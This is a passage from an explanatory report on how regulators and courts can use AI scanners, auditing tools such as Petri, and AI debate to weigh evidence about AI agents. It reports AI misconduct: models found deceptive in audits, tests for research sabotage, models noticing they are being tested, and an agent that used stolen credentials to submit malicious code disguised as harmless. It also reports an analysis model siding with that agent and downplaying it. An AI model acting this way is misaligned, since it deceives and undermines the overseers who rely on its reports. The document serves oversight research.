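Here v, the share of messages that are violations, is 0.1%. If the supplier had tested the same scanner on a sample in which half the messages were violations, about 99% of the flags would have been right. An official who reads the supplier's test results should therefore ask what share of the test sample were violations.

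The scanner still saves a lot of reading. At one message a minute, the full set would take about 1,167 hours to read, but the 762 flagged messages would take under 13, so an official could read each one before acting on it.

The seven violations that the scanner missed are much harder to find. If the official read 500 unflagged messages chosen at random, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including even one of them. If the official found none, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 3 in 500, or about 415 violations among all the unflagged messages.

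Planting violations, as the Australian committee could have done in OpenAI's data, gives a better answer for the same effort. If an engineer hides 100 realistic violations among the messages and the scanner finds 90, its true detection rate is probably between 82% and 95%. The official could then estimate that there were about 70 real violations, including the 63 confirmed ones. This works only if the planted messages are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

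### Running tests

Anthropic's *Petri* describes an open-source tool, released in October 2025, that lets a researcher test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* sets out the steps. To test a company's AI agent, a regulator's engineer would start with a short instruction, for example that a customer urgently needs a report and the figures are in a folder the agent is not allowed to open. An "auditor" model would turn this into a detailed scenario, play the customer over several turns and invent the responses of any software the agent tried to use. It could also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A "judge" model would then score the transcript against fixed criteria.

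The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first trial, on 14 leading models, found deception and other problems. Anthropic says AISI used a version of Petri when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, before the tool's public release. AISI has since made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

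Petri comes with more than 170 ready-made instructions. A regulator that ran 170 of them 20 times each would have 3,400 transcripts but far fewer independent tests.

A model can tell from the invented software in a test that it is being tested. Petri's third version therefore has an add-on that can run tests with a product's real standing instructions and the software that surrounds the model in that product. Developers often keep these private, so an outside tester may need the developer's help to make the test realistic.

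In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of its AI testing tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation, because it wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The transfer helps, because no AI developer now decides what the tool looks for. But a regulator that used Claude as both auditor and judge in a test of Claude would still depend on Anthropic's models for its results.

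### Explaining evidence to a layperson

A judge with a transcript of several hundred thousand tokens needs a shorter account that somebody can check. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that produces one for people who review evaluations. The user describes the type of test and the activities of interest. Scanners then extract facts from the transcript, and some scanners use a language model to classify what the agent was doing at each point. The tool then writes a report that links each result to its source in the transcript. The paper demonstrates the tool on one run in which an agent did AI research. A judge could use the links to read the passage behind any disputed sentence, but might still need an expert to determine whether the passage supports it.

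An explanation without links could easily mislead the people who most need one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their first answer, language models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. A judge who is new to AI will usually be in the less confident group. In one experiment, arguing for the truth also gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, and the study suggests that this advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive.

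### Two AI advisers and a less informed judge

A second adviser arguing the opposite might expose such falsehoods. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question, with a person or a weaker model judging which is right. They hoped that a judge who could not find the answer alone could still recognise the better argument.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between AI models with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, in arguments of at most 150 words. The judge could not see the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. For comparison, some judges had no help, and others had a single adviser who argued for one answer, which was wrong half the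 time.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive models made the judge more accurate when two advisers argued opposing sides, but less accurate when there was only one adviser. But verified quotations mainly supply missing information, and a regulator that already has the developer's logs needs help understanding them.

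In later experiments, the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

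In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a regulator might get most of the benefit from one independent critique.

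Debate has also helped people judge subjects they know little about, but they were still often wrong afterward. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, participants chose between two statements about scientific and technical developments before and after reading a short debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken view. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. When groups combined their answers by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the groups' accuracy is too low to settle a court case by debate alone.

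Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be chance. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Deliberation could therefore move a panel of identical AI judges away from the right answer.

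A regulator that wants to try debate should give the advisers a question whose parts it can check. An official with a pocket calculator can check a critic's claim that 3,000 clean tests are too few. If the advisers disagree about why an agent opened a file, the official has much less to check and may choose the more fluent argument.

### The supplier's own model, shared errors and misleading records

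The best tool for examining a developer's records may be the developer's own model. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators used the same model to study the attack. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, had to remove a filter that interfered with the analysis, and controlled how fast the investigators could use the model. It raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute during the inquiry, which helped a great deal, but a less cooperative company could have refused. Broadband Breakfast quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier's warning of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with enough computing power can do the research needed to hold AI companies to account.

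The records can also mislead the model that reads them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent replied that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. METR saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied, but could not rule out deception elsewhere in the analysis.

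The second reviewer was no help there because it had the same weakness as the first. Suppose two scanners each miss 10% of violations and a message counts as missed only if both overlook it. If m is the share each one misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation of misses (r) | Share that both scanners miss | Expected misses out of 70 violations |
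|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 7 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second scanner still catches almost half of the violations the first one missed. But if the regulator assumed independence, it would expect to have missed fewer than one violation when the likely number is about four. A second scanner also adds false alarms. If it raised them as often as the first and independently of it, the total would nearly double, to about 1,390.

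In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which meant that together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Correlated errors reduce the value of consulting several human experts in the same way. The most accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

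Buying from several suppliers therefore helps, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, which is a good reason to mix suppliers. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two tended to be wrong on the same items. A regulator cannot tell from brand names how independent two tools are. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring this independence on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

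Planted violations can serve as those examples, and can also test whether a tool favours its maker's products. An engineer could hide 100 violations in records of the developer's own model and 100 similar ones in records of a rival's. If the developer's tool found 80 of the first and 95 of the second, the regulator would have good reason to use a different tool to examine that developer. The comparison would not detect bias in a tool that recognised planted violations and treated them differently from real ones.

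People also need to read some of the records themselves. Dubois and colleagues recommend that human readers label a sample without seeing the scanner's answers, and that the sample include messages the scanner did not flag. This is a poor way to find very rare misses, but people can notice a mistake that every model makes. Their work may get harder. Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than the help investigators get from better models.

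### How judges use language models

Many judges have tried language models, but usually for ordinary legal work. A survey in late 2025 approached 502 randomly chosen US federal judges, and 112 replied (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026). More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). The share among all federal judges could be lower if judges interested in AI were more likely to reply. Legal research was the most common use, and only 22.4% of respondents used AI weekly or daily (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026).

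One in three judges in the survey allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20% formally banned it and nearly 18% discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. A party may therefore not know whether AI helped prepare a decision in its case.

The common guidance for British judges, which the senior judiciary updated in April 2025, requires any use of AI to be consistent with the judiciary's duty to protect the integrity of the administration of justice. Burges Salmon's *AI use in the courts* explains that judges can use a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps the data they enter secure.

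Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge, described his use of Copilot in *Evans v HMRC* in August 2025. The case concerned offshore trusts, and the taxpayers wanted documents from the tax authority, HMRC. McNall had Copilot summarise the documents before him, treated the summaries as a first draft and checked that they were accurate. McGurk's *Use of AI in the Tribunal* quotes his statement that he did not use AI for legal research. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* reports that he thought the case suitable because it was a procedural matter he could decide on paper.

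McNall could check Copilot's summaries because he could read and understand the documents. If he had asked Copilot whether a developer's tests supported the developer's claim about an AI agent, he could not have checked the answer without knowing how to evaluate such tests.

### What a court has to add

A court that uses AI on a disputed technical question should tell the parties before it decides. McNall told them only in his decision. That matters little for summaries he had checked, but a judge who privately asked a language model which expert was right would in effect be consulting a third expert whom neither side could question.

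People also need to know when a public body has used AI against them. Linklaters' *UK's HMRC ordered to provide details regarding use of AI* reports that a British tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it had used AI in decisions on tax relief for research. The tribunal found that HMRC had not been open enough to allow public debate. Its decision does not bind other courts. Without such an answer, a company that had lost its tax relief would not know whether there was an AI system to challenge.

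The parties then need a real chance to contest the output. A developer accused on the basis of a scanner's results should receive the name and version of the model, its instructions, the records it searched and its results on planted cases. The developer could then rerun the search or try another model. Docent makes this easier because it runs analyses through a written program that the other side could inspect. If a supplier refuses to disclose a tool's error rates and validation studies, a court may have to exclude the results. According to National Law Review, the proposed Rule 707 would lead courts to exclude results from some proprietary tools for this reason.

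Contesting an analysis can be expensive. Repeating one on the scale of the Hugging Face investigation might cost a claimant hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing alone. The court could ask the party relying on the tool to pay for a limited rerun, or appoint one expert to act for both sides and plant test cases.

Finally, the judge has to give reasons that do not depend on trust in the tool. "The scanner flagged 762 messages" is a poor reason for finding a violation, since most of the flags may be wrong. The judge could rely on the 63 messages that a person read and confirmed, and cite what the agent did in each. To find that there were about 70 violations in all, the judge would need an expert to explain how often the scanner misses one. A regulator needs less evidence to decide where to investigate, and could reasonably ask the developer for the full log on the basis of a single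 flag.
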